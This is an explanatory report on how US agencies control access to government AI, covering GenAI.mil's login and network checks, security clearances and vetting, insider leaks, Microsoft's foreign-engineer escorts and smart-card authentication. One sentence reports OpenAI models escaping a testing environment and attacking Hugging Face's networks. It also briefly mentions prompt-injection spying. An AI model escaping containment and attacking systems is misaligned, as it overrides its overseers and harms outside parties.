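# Access control for government AI models and code: cleared personnel, federal accounts and restricted networks

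## What agencies restrict and how a request for access is checked

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who may use a system and what they may do with it. For government AI, the rules cover the staff who ask a model questions, the engineers who read the code around it, and the few people who handle its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. United States agencies rely mostly on background checks, smart cards, lists of approved accounts and separate networks, all of which are older than AI. They have also had to add permissions for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user.

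GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's general-purpose AI platform, applies several of these controls each time someone opens it. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched the platform on December 9, 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok followed on August 31, 2026.

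### One question, five checks

Suppose a civilian supply clerk at a Marine Corps base wants a summary of a long repair contract. The contract is marked CUI, for controlled unclassified information, which means that it is not classified but that a law or government-wide policy requires agencies to safeguard it. She opens GenAI.mil and uploads the file.

A user must be eligible for access, but eligibility for GenAI.mil is broad. The Department of Defense (DoD) opened it to military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, and the work is unclassified, so nobody needs a security clearance (an official finding that a person may be trusted with classified information). Many other DoD systems require an individual application. When software processes these applications, a guide from the DoD's chief information officer requires the software to check the details the applicant entered against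 authoritative personnel and identity records.

Next she has to show that she is the person in those records, a step called authentication. At launch the site admitted only people with a Common Access Card, the department's smart card, according to Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*. An application can leave the card check to an identity provider, a service that verifies the credential once and confirms the user's identity to other systems. AFCEA's *DISA To Federate ICAM Instances Across the DoD and Military* described how the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's shared technology, set out to create a single identity provider for several applications. This lets users log in much less often, but anyone who passes the identity provider's check as someone else gets into every application that relies on it.

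A genuine identity can still be the wrong kind for access. A clerk probably has a personal Google account that Google can authenticate, but that doesn't confirm her job. GenAI.mil requires a department identity. A civilian platform can exclude personal accounts with a domain allowlist, a rule that admits only accounts at listed internet domains, such as those ending in .gov.

Access also depends on the network. According to Lopez's account of the launch, only people on the department's nonclassified network could open the site, and ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers, confirmed that outside networks could not reach it. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), the order that adopted the platform for the service, also requires users to work on government-furnished equipment. In practice the clerk meets the network check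 before any of the others, so on her laptop at home she would be blocked before she could show her card.

The last step is authorization, which determines what a user may do once the system has identified her. She may upload a contract because the platform is approved for CUI. In January 2026 she could not upload a list of her colleagues' Social Security numbers, because the Marine Corps order barred all personally identifiable information. The authorization in force at the end of November 2026 allows it, although her card, account and network have not changed. Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marines, lists 36 permitted categories of personal data, including biometrics, passport details, religious preference and Social Security numbers.

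Under the published rules, the clerk does most of this last check. A card reader can reject a bad card, but the content safeguards that Lopez and the portal describe are a green banner showing what users may share, an instruction not to submit anything when in doubt, and discipline for those who get it wrong. Some permitted and forbidden categories are hard to tell apart. The list of permitted personal data includes "Medical Information", but medical records and other protected health information are forbidden, so a clerk with a note about a Marine's knee injury has to work out which category it belongs to.

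The site also has to prove its identity to users. A pop-up on office computers announced GenAI.mil, and some employees suspected a cybersecurity test or an actual attack. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts from earlier reporting that at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had got in. Posters and an email from Secretary Pete Hegseth confirmed that the site was real. The suspicion was reasonable, because a convincing fake of the site could have collected whatever people typed into it, and an email is not much harder to fake than a pop-up.

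### Grades of information and of systems

Information is classified when an authorized official has judged that its disclosure would harm national security and has marked it accordingly. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, defines three levels by the harm expected from disclosure: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. GenAI.mil may not process information at any of these levels. The Marine guide also excludes material from special access programs, which are closed to anyone not specifically approved, whatever their clearance.

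Most office work involves CUI, which ranks below the classified levels and can include contracts, personnel files and investigative records. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that frontier models would spread to the department's secret and top secret networks and into special access programs. Each of those moves changes who is eligible for access and which network they must use.

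A separate label, "national security system," applies to whole systems that the government uses for intelligence, for codes and ciphers that protect national security, for military command, as part of a weapon, or for classified work. It also covers systems critical to military or intelligence missions, but not those used for routine business such as payroll. National security systems are exempt from many civilian technology rules and follow their own, usually stricter, security standards. Unclassified tools may have to meet those standards too. The Department of the Air Force's earlier chatbot, NIPRGPT, ran on the unclassified network but got its permission to operate by meeting requirements written for national security systems, according to the department's *NIPRGPT FAQ*.

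### What a thief would take

An agency with an AI system has to protect use of the model, the data people put into it, the source code and the weights. These need different defenses because a thief gets something different from each.

Use is the ability to query the model and have it carry out tasks. If the model is a commercial product, this access may be worth little to an intruder. Technology analyst Roger Entner told ClearanceJobs that GenAI.mil "is the regular Google Gemini dressed up in camouflage," and anyone can open an ordinary Gemini account. An intruder gains much more from the data stored in a user's account. GenAI.mil keeps chat histories and accepts uploaded files, so one hijacked account may expose months of work. Experts cited in TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform* warned that attackers who compromised accounts or workstations could spy through prompt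 injection, which means planting hidden instructions in text that a model reads.

The data consists of documents, questions and answers. A thief needs no skill with AI to use it, since a stolen contract is useful as it stands. The questions alone can be revealing, since a hundred queries about one port suggest that somebody is planning something there. Data can also leak without a thief if a company trains its public models on what government users type. OpenAI has said that it does not train its public models on material from GenAI.mil and that the data stays isolated in the government environment, according to Oliverio (2026) in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*.

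Source code consists of the human-written programs that train a model, run it, connect it to databases and enforce permissions. A thief who has the code can search it at leisure for flaws and for passwords that a programmer left inside, and can copy the agency's methods. The code does not include the trained model, so the thief would still have to train one at considerable expense.

A complete copy of the weights is a copy of the trained model, so a holder with suitable hardware and software can use it without an account, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and practice attacks on it in private before trying them on the original. If an agency has trained the model further on sensitive records, the weights may also contain traces of those records.

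On GenAI.mil, the clerk sends text to a server and gets text back, without access to the model's weights. An agency that buys a hosted model like this is mostly responsible for controlling use and data, while the company and whoever runs the servers are largely responsible for guarding the weights. An agency that trains its own model is responsible for all four.

A defender can stop someone from using a model, because every question is a new request to a machine that somebody else controls, and they can disable the account, cancel the card or withdraw the product. Governments do this quite often. The Army blocked NIPRGPT, an Air Force tool, from its networks in April 2025, and the tool shut down that December to make way for GenAI.mil, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reported. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies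 to stop using the products of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, after the company sought contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered personnel to purge its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in late August that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the end of September as the outer deadline for the government-wide withdrawal, about seven months after the directive. Cutting off a product that people already depend on can therefore be slow, but it is possible, and access can be restored.

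None of these controls work on a copied weight file, because the holder runs it on their own machines, where the owner can't disable a login or read a log. Deleting the original doesn't affect the copy. An agency can't recall stolen documents or code either, but it can change a compromised plan, replace a password or repair a flaw. Stolen weights keep working as well as before, and the owner can do little except wait for better models to make them less interesting. An agency can therefore leave some misuse of a model to be caught after it has begun, but it has to prevent the weights from being copied.

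### Who the controls are meant to stop

Outside criminals mostly want money, and they can make it from personal records. GenAI.mil's rules now allow Social Security numbers and financial information, which makes an account there more attractive to them than it was at launch. The card and network requirements are meant to keep out such people, who usually start with a stolen password and no way onto a military network.

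Foreign intelligence services may want the same files for other reasons, and they can take their time getting them. A service that fails to break in over the network can try to take over a workstation already connected to it, or recruit someone who works at the agency.

An insider is an employee or contractor who abuses access that the agency granted. Checks that stop a stranger do not stop an insider, who is eligible, holds a real card and uses the right computer. Agencies can reduce the risk by giving each person access to less and keeping records of what they do.

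Careless staff mean no harm, but they paste classified paragraphs into unclassified tools or put CUI into a public chatbot because it is handier. Defense Department policy forbids putting CUI into any tool not approved for it. Jim Purtilo, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, compared the launch of GenAI.mil to handing everyone in the department "a loaded gun" and hoped that instructions would come with it. Yet tight restrictions can make carelessness worse. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that before the platform launched, "it wasn't really clear where to go" for AI (DefenseScoop, 2026). People with no approved tool are likely to find an unapproved one, so making the official system easy to get into helps protect against careless use.

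Agencies need to monitor programs as well as people. A program may log in to other systems through a service account, which belongs to the software rather than to a person. GenAI.mil's users had built 100,000 agents by April 2026, according to Harper, and by June the Department of War put the number at "hundreds of thousands". Agents with too much access can do damage that nobody ordered. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, got out of a testing environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*.

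### How many people are inside

GenAI.mil passed one million unique users within two months of its launch, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By September 22, 2026, Mazol put the total at 1.7 million out of a workforce of about 3 million, with roughly half a million people using AI nearly every day. A day or so after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure from a top department official in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

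A single week cannot have more users than the platform has ever had, so the two officials either counted users differently or used figures from different dates. Different dates seem likely to explain at least part of the discrepancy, because the department was already giving a figure of 1.7 million at the end of August. The baseline for measuring growth is less reliable. Officials often say that only 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before GenAI.mil, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that NIPRGPT alone had 80,000 users in its first three months and 700,000 by the time it closed. Use did grow, but probably less steeply than the official comparison implies.

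By any recent count, more than half of one of the world's largest workforces has been cleared. A clearance requirement that so many people meet can keep outsiders out, but an agency can learn little from it about the intentions of the people it lets in.

Civilian agencies have no single platform of this size. The General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency, runs USAi, a shared site where agencies can try models from several companies. MeriTalk reported more than 25 agencies on it in June 2026. Other agencies buy access directly. The Department of Health and Human Services has made several of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models available to its entire staff, and any agency enrolled as a ChatGPT Enterprise customer can use them, including for controlled unclassified information (CUI).

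Those models reached federal customers one day after their public release on July 9, 2026. OpenAI could offer them that quickly because FedRAMP, the government's security authorization for cloud products, applies to a whole service, and OpenAI added the models to a service that was already authorized.

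## Security clearances and need to know

The Pentagon is now installing commercial models on secret and top secret networks, which, unlike GenAI.mil, are open only to people with clearances. This includes both the analysts who use the models and the company engineers who fix them. Under Executive Order 13526, a person with a clearance may read a particular document only if they have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that an authorized government task requires that specific information.

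### How a person gets a clearance

An engineer hired by a defense contractor to maintain a language model on a secret network can't apply for a clearance herself. An agency, or a company already approved for classified work, has to sponsor her by certifying that the job requires access.

She then fills in a questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86, about where she has lived and worked, her foreign relatives and contacts, her debts, her drug use and any arrests. A simpler form is being introduced, but agencies collected only just over 300 of them between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting reform, also reports that 2.9 percent of submissions are rejected for faulty paperwork and that each takes an average of 12.5 days to correct.

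Investigators then compare the engineer's answers with police, credit and other records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview her and people who know her. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) performs about 95 percent of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO.

After the investigation, an adjudicator, who is usually not the investigator, decides whether the applicant is eligible. The adjudicator applies thirteen published guidelines, which cover matters such as foreign influence, financial problems, drug use and misuse of computers. Few facts disqualify an applicant by themselves, and the adjudicator weighs how serious and how recent each one is. A debt that the applicant disclosed and is paying off counts less against them than one they hid.

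An applicant who is granted a clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement that binds her for life, and her security office briefs her on the rules. Some material is held in compartments, and access to them requires a separate approval and another signature.

Vetting continues after a clearance is granted. Investigators used to recheck cleared people only every five or ten years, so problems that arose in between could go unnoticed. Under continuous vetting, automated systems check criminal, financial and other records all the time, and an alert prompts someone to look into the case. DCSA stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Contractors now update their questionnaires every five years instead (Smith, 2026, *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*).

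The new checks find issues that nobody had reported, but someone still has to resolve them. The number of alerts waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). ClearanceJobs reported that contractors told officials some employees with open alerts stay in trusted positions but get stuck when they try to move to a new program. The backlog can therefore let employees with serious alerts keep their access while needlessly keeping others out of new programs.

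### Suitability checks and citizenship rules

An ordinary federal employee with a government email account has usually passed a suitability check, which assesses whether a person's character and conduct make them fit for government work, but not whether they can be trusted with secrets.

The same type of investigation can be used for a security clearance and for a job that doesn't require one. Under the system that agencies are now adopting, the Low Tier covers low-risk jobs and routine access to buildings and computers. The Moderate Tier covers Secret clearances and some "public trust" positions, where misconduct could damage confidence in the government without harming national security. The High Tier covers Top Secret clearances and the riskiest public trust positions. A benefits official and an intelligence clerk may therefore go through the same tier of investigation, though only the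 clerk receives a clearance.

Citizenship rules cover only legal status, so millions of Americans meet all of them without ever having had a background investigation. With rare exceptions, only citizens can get clearances. The Defense Department's rule for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data also admits permanent residents. Export-control law uses a similar category, the "US person," which includes permanent residents and some refugees. A French engineer with a green card could therefore work on that defense cloud but couldn't normally hold a clearance.

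### How many people are cleared, and how long it takes

The most recent detailed count is seven years old. On October 1, 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information, including about 1.4 million at Top Secret, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). Only 2,949,756 of them had access. The rest held eligibility in case they needed it, as many military personnel do.

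GAO gives a later figure of 5.4 million for October 2022, but that includes people who are eligible for a sensitive position and may never see classified information. In December 2024, DCSA's director said that roughly four million clearance holders were in continuous vetting, according to Government Executive (2025). Probably somewhat more than four million people still hold clearances.

For contractors, an initial Top Secret clearance took 243 days on average in the latest quarterly figures from DCSA, which ClearanceJobs published. Starting the case took 20 days, investigation took 97 and adjudication took 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days. Adjudication took longer than investigation for both, so hiring more investigators would fix less than half of the delay.

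Government-wide figures look better. The fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases take around 150 days on average from start to finish, against a target of 75. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that this average includes a very large number of military recruits, so it is a poor guide to a contractor's own wait. The council has begun reporting all cases, including the slowest tenth, which makes the reported times longer but more representative.

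Older statistics on clearance timeliness are unreliable. GAO checked the timeliness data of selected agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 86 percent of it inaccurate, mostly because of a calculation method that made the process look faster than it was. One of the seven agencies it examined had submitted no data, and an official there said nobody had told the agency it had to.

According to the council's partial data, about 80 percent of new workers start before the final decision, on a preliminary determination. This is a quick judgment based on fingerprints, a clean form and a few productive record checks. Work with classified material still requires at least an interim clearance.

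### Two leakers who passed

Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance and worked for contractors as a systems administrator at the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of classified documents about surveillance. The House intelligence committee concluded in a 2016 review that he had removed more than 1.5 million documents. It also found that he had obtained colleagues' credentials by deception and used his administrator's rights to search their personal drives. Snowden disputed the committee's account.

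Snowden's vetting had been poor. A federal review of his 2011 reinvestigation, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2013, found that investigators had not verified his explanation of an earlier security violation and had learned little from anyone besides his mother and girlfriend. But a better investigation might not have stopped him. Snowden said he acted to expose unlawful surveillance, and a credit check would not reveal that motive.

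Edward Snowden's access is easier to criticize, because administrators can often reach files they don't need to read for their jobs. After his leak, the NSA promised to cut the number of people with such privileges, but the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2016 that it had not done so effectively.

Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit and had a Top Secret clearance. From 2022 he posted classified material, much of it about the war in Ukraine, to chat groups on Discord, a platform popular with video game players. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, and a federal judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

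The Air Force inspector general's report of December 2023 is mostly about the people around Jack Teixeira. Members of his unit had seen him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job, and once saw him taking notes. Some of them didn't report everything they knew because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that the leaks would have ended months earlier if they had spoken up. On night shifts he could print documents with nobody watching. The report also found that people in the unit had inconsistent ideas of what "need to know" meant. The unit had encouraged its technical staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered.

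Continuous vetting would probably not have caught either man in time, because it searches outside records and the behavior that gave them away happened at work. Stronger evidence was available to colleagues and in computer logs, and several of Teixeira's colleagues had already seen it.

### Why the number of readers matters

Suppose that each person who can read a certain file has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The rate is invented, since nobody knows the real one. If 1,000 people can read the file, and each person's decision is independent of everyone else's, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

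1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

With 50 readers, the chance is about 0.5 percent.

To get the same reduction from vetting alone, an agency would have to make each of the 1,000 readers twenty times less likely to leak. No background investigation could plausibly do that with people who have already passed one. Removing 950 of them from the access list is much easier, provided they don't need the file.

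Readers' decisions to leak are not quite independent, since one employee may recruit another, or a whole office may be angry about the same policy. These connections can't raise the chance of at least one leak above the sum of the individual chances, which is 10 percent for 1,000 readers. If leaks come in clusters, leak-free years are more common, but years with leaks tend to have more of them. The assumption that everyone carries the same risk is more misleading. Snowden counted as one reader but could reach the files of many, and an agency that trims its list of analysts while ignoring its administrators has overlooked the people with the widest access.

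Need to know can also keep information from people who could make sense of it, because nobody thought to give them access. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 concluded that agencies had held back information from one another and urged them to adopt a "need-to-share" culture instead. AI systems worsen this conflict between restricting and sharing information, because a model is most useful when it can search everything, but a model that searches everything for any user gives every user access to the whole collection.

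### The vendor's staff

Agencies can't run commercial models without help from the companies that make them. A company needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before its employees can hold clearances for classified contracts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects these companies. It conducted over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and documented 815 security violations (GAO, 2026).

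Microsoft's "digital escorts" show what can happen when one person has the clearance and another has the expertise. The Defense Department barred foreigners from its sensitive unclassified cloud systems, but Microsoft relied on engineers around the world to maintain its products. The news organization ProPublica, which exposed the practice in July 2025, reported that Microsoft had used the escorts to get around this rule for nearly a decade.

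When an engineer in China picked up a maintenance request, an escort in the United States with a security clearance joined the engineer on a video call and pasted the commands the engineer sent into the government's system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month. The contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour and up. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and programming skill was only "highly preferred."

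"People are getting these jobs because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers," one escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts would have no idea. He thought the arrangement still provided a recording and a witness. Microsoft said that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that a separate internal review screened requests. ProPublica found no proof that any engineer had attacked the government this way. But the lack of known incidents is weak evidence that there were none, because the escorts couldn't recognize an attack.

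The arrangement fell short of National Institute of Standards and Technology guidance for on-site maintenance, which called for escorts who were both cleared and technically qualified. Senior Pentagon officials said they had not known about the arrangement. Microsoft said it had disclosed it, but ProPublica later found that the security plan the company submitted in 2025 didn't mention China or foreign engineers.

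In July 2025, Microsoft promised to stop using engineers in China for Pentagon cloud systems. Defense Secretary Hegseth sent the company a formal letter of concern and demanded an outside audit, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems*. In September, the Pentagon changed its rules for cloud providers. Foreign staff may come only from "non-adversarial countries," escorts must be technically qualified in the system concerned, and logs must record who gave each command, who supervised, and the engineer's country of origin, as ProPublica reported.

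In December 2025 Congress wrote into law a ban on direct and indirect access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. ProPublica describes the ban as applying to people "based in" those countries, while GovWin's market analysis, *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, describes it as applying to their citizens. Only GovWin's description would cover a Chinese citizen working in Dublin.

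Escorting is still legal, and the Defense Department's rules don't bind civilian agencies. According to ProPublica, Microsoft's foreign engineers had also worked under escort on its cloud for civilian government customers, which the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used for investigations. The Pentagon didn't answer when ProPublica asked in December 2025 about the status of the Pentagon's inquiries.

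Microsoft is also one of eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, along with Amazon Web Services, Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Little is known about what those agreements require of company engineers. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the agreements except that they permit "lawful operational use," and asked for the full text (Warren, 2026).

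OpenAI has revealed the most about its cleared staff. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), about a deal OpenAI reached in February, promises "cleared forward-deployed OpenAI engineers," who work alongside the customer, and "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop." The post quotes contract language on surveillance and weapons but only describes the staffing terms, without giving the number of these people, the level of their clearances or what they may see. Warren asked whether the language in OpenAI's May agreement was the same as in February.

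Cleared researchers could be valuable because, when a model behaves strangely on a classified network, the people best able to explain it may not be allowed to read the conversation. Anthropic built its Claude Gov models for classified work and trained them to refuse less when handling classified material. This makes expert observation more useful but also limits it to fewer experts.

Vendor staff on site can also make a product hard to remove. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department while competitors had been slower to provide such engineers.

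### A private version of clearances

AI companies that keep their most capable models outside government can't simply order clearances for their staff. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, draft of March 2026) proposes a substitute. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a degree of protection meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The draft sorts every position in a company into one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights.

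| Level | What the employee accepts | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Standard nondisclosure agreement and notice of monitoring | Background disclosure form; repeat screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Same as SenL-1 | Disclosure form |
| SenL-3 | Also reports foreign contacts and limits outside jobs | Disclosure form |
| SenL-4 | Also gives notice of travel and accepts two-person approval for critical operations | Disclosure form, plus interviews with the employee and references |
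| SenL-5 | Also follows special custodian rules and accepts restrictions after leaving | Same as SenL-4; repeat screening every 13 months |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86," a copy of the government questionnaire. The company checks the answers against whatever sources it can lawfully use. Monitoring also gets stricter with each level. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

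Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest that private companies can feasibly get to government clearances, and they doubt that it is enough. They list the question among the draft's main unresolved problems and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. Their doubt seems justified, because a company can't search intelligence files for an applicant's name. Lying on the government's form is also a federal crime, while someone who lies on a company's form will usually lose only the job.

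Government vetting would not remove the insider risk either, since Snowden and Teixeira both passed it and still leaked classified material. The draft's requirement that two people approve critical operations on the weights probably protects them better than any of its screening, because it still works when the screening has failed.

### Whether the protection is worth the delay

If a contractor had hired an engineer to support GPT-5.6 on a top secret network the day the model reached federal customers, she would have waited eight months, on average, for her clearance. By then, a different model might well have replaced GPT-5.6.

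The Performance Accountability Council admits that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting, though it gives no number. The loss is probably worse in AI than in most fields, because companies recruit many of their researchers abroad and specialists who don't want to wait have other well-paid offers. The questionnaires also create a security risk, because the resulting files describe the debts, relatives and past mistakes of people who hold secrets. In 2015, breaches at the government's personnel office exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people, according to GAO.

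The benefit of vetting is harder to measure. ODNI withheld the percentage of intelligence-agency cases that end in denial from the public copy of its 2019 report, and even that figure wouldn't show how many of the rejected people would have done harm. GAO placed the clearance process on its list of high-risk programs in 2018 partly because the government had no measures of investigation quality. Vetting surely keeps out some people with obvious problems, discourages others from applying, and gives the government legal leverage over those who pass. But nobody can quantify its effect, whereas the effect of a shorter access list is simple to calculate.

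The case for full vetting is strongest for administrators and weight custodians, since there are few of them and each could do enormous damage. It is weaker for people who only query a model, if the system limits what each can retrieve and keeps a record. Maintenance engineers are the hardest case. The Pentagon's new escort rule requires someone who has a clearance and also understands the code, and $18 an hour is too little to hire a person with both qualifications.

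## Smart cards, single sign-on and the removal of accounts

Agencies use background investigations to decide whom to trust, and smart cards to check that person's identity at each login. Civilian agencies issue the PIV (personal identity verification) card, which works like the Defense Department's Common Access Card, or CAC. The cards are very hard to defeat directly. Intruders have more success forging the message that confirms a login to other services, or using an account that nobody closed when its owner left.

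### What the card proves

The card's chip holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. *Personal Identity Verification (PIV)*, the card standard that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) last revised in 2022, requires the chip to generate its main login key itself and never export it, so even the office that issues the card has no copy. The matching public key, which can only check signatures, is on the card in a certificate, a small file that identifies the card and carries an approved issuer's signature.

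A login then goes as follows:

1. The server reads the certificate and checks who signed it. The signer has a certificate from a higher authority, and this chain has to end at an authority that the server already trusts.
2. The server checks that the certificate has not expired and that the issuer has not revoked it. Issuers publish lists of revoked certificates and run an online service that answers questions about a single one.
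3. The cardholder types a PIN to unlock the card. The card checks the PIN itself, so the server never receives it.
4. The server sends a challenge, a random string that it has not used before, and the card signs it with the private key.
5. The server checks the signature with the public key from the certificate.
6. The server takes the card's unique identifier from the certificate and looks up what its holder may do.

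RSA, one of the signature methods that these cards use, relies on remainders. In a toy version, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the challenge is 4, the card raises it to the seventh power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder:

4^7 mod 33 = 16

The server raises that answer to the third power and does the same division:

16^3 mod 33 = 4

The result matches the challenge, so whoever answered must have had the private key. Anyone can work out the 7 in this example by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. A real card uses a number more than 600 digits long, and there is no known practical way to split a number that size.

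The PIN protects a lost card. It has at least six digits, and the card locks after at most ten wrong tries in a row. If six-digit PINs were chosen at random, a thief could guess the PIN for about one stolen card in 100,000. People don't choose numbers at random, so a thief's real odds are better, and NIST tells issuers to discourage choices like 123456 or part of a phone number.

Once the cardholder has typed the PIN, the card may answer further login challenges without requiring it again, so malicious software on her computer could log in to other services while the card is in the reader. The standard is stricter about the separate key for signing documents and requires the cardholder to authenticate for each signature.

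The certificate may also record the status of the cardholder's background investigation as of the day of issue. If continuous vetting later raises an alert, a server can't detect that from the card, so somebody has to revoke the certificate or change the person's permissions.

NIST grades logins at three authentication assurance levels, which it revised in 2025 in its digital identity guidelines, Special Publication 800-63-4. Level 1 requires a single factor, such as a password. Level 2 requires two, and the application must also offer a login method that resists phishing, though users don't have to choose it. At level 3, users must use such a method. NIST's *PIV Cardholder Authentication* puts a login with card and PIN at level 3. A second key on the card works without the PIN, but a remote login with that key reaches only level 1.

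A separate scale rates how carefully the issuer verified the applicant's identity. The PIV process also meets the top level of this scale, but NIST accepts the background investigation in place of some of the identity documents that level would otherwise require. A careless investigation can therefore weaken the proof of identity as well as the judgment of character.

Agencies take time to adopt new editions of NIST's guidance. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the shared AI site USAi, issued its *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2025) in September, two months after NIST's revision, and the guide still follows the previous edition. GSA promises to adopt the new edition in its next release, but it requires itself to update such procedures only every three years. The guide does require more than a password from every user, and it treats contractors with regular access like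 employees.

### Why a fake login page fails

Most phishing that defeats a second factor works by relay. An employee follows a link to a copy of her agency's login page and types her password and the six-digit code from her phone. The attacker's software enters both on the real site within seconds. The code is still valid, so the site lets the attacker in.

A random challenge makes a recording of an earlier login useless, but a fake site could still fetch a live challenge from the real server and pass it to the employee's card. This relay fails because the card's signature is tied to a single connection. According to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, PIV and CAC logins use a form of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, in which the user's side also has to prove its identity. The browser and server exchange fresh random values when they open a connection, and the card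 signs a record of that exchange. If an employee is on the fake site, her card signs the record of her connection to that site. The attacker's connection to the real server has a different record, so the real server rejects the signature.

The card's method works even if the attacker has tricked a certificate authority into issuing the fake site a certificate in the real site's name. Passkeys and the security keys sold to consumers tie the login to the site's name, so they could fail against this attack. NIST accepts both methods as phishing-resistant but considers the card's method more secure.

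The employees who suspected that the GenAI.mil pop-up was an attack therefore had to worry only about what they might type or upload, not about their card login.

Federal policy goes further than NIST's level 2. In January 2022 the White House budget office ordered agencies to require phishing-resistant logins from their staff and contractors by the end of September 2024, and to stop accepting texted codes, phone calls and simple approval prompts. The order matters because a smart card does little to protect an account that also accepts a password alone. The Interior Department's inspector general reported in January 2023 that auditors had cracked 18,174 of the 85,944 department passwords they tested, or 21 percent. The most common was "Password-1234". Interior's employees had smart cards, but many of its most important systems didn't require a second factor.

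### One login for many services

An AI company with dozens of government customers usually leaves card checks to each agency's identity provider, an arrangement called federation. When an employee opens the AI service, it redirects her browser to the identity provider, which runs the card login and sends back a signed statement. The statement identifies the user, the identity provider and the intended service, and specifies when it expires. It can also list her office and groups.

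Two formats are common, the older SAML and the newer OpenID Connect, and the service checks both in much the same way. It verifies the signature, confirms that the statement came from a provider it trusts, and rejects a statement that has expired or that names a different service. If services didn't check the name, a dishonest one could use the statement it received about a user to log in elsewhere as her.

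If the user is new, the AI service can create her account when she logs in and add her to the groups listed in the statement. A contract specialist, for example, might be added to a group that can search a library of old contracts. This just-in-time method works well for new employees, but it doesn't remove accounts when employees leave, because it runs only when someone logs in.

Agencies can close that gap with SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, which lets the identity provider send changes to the AI service whether or not the user logs in. The provider can create an account before an employee starts, move her to another group when her job changes and deactivate the account when she leaves.

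Since August 18, 2025, FedRAMP (2025), the federal cloud authorization program, has given review priority to chatbots and similar AI services for everyday use by federal workers. To get priority, a service must offer single sign-on, SCIM and role-based access control, which attaches permissions to jobs instead of individuals. The company must keep anything a model learns from a customer's data inside that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise. It must also show demand from at least five major agencies or have a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers, and be able to qualify within two months under FedRAMP's faster process, known as 20x. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product on the priority list.

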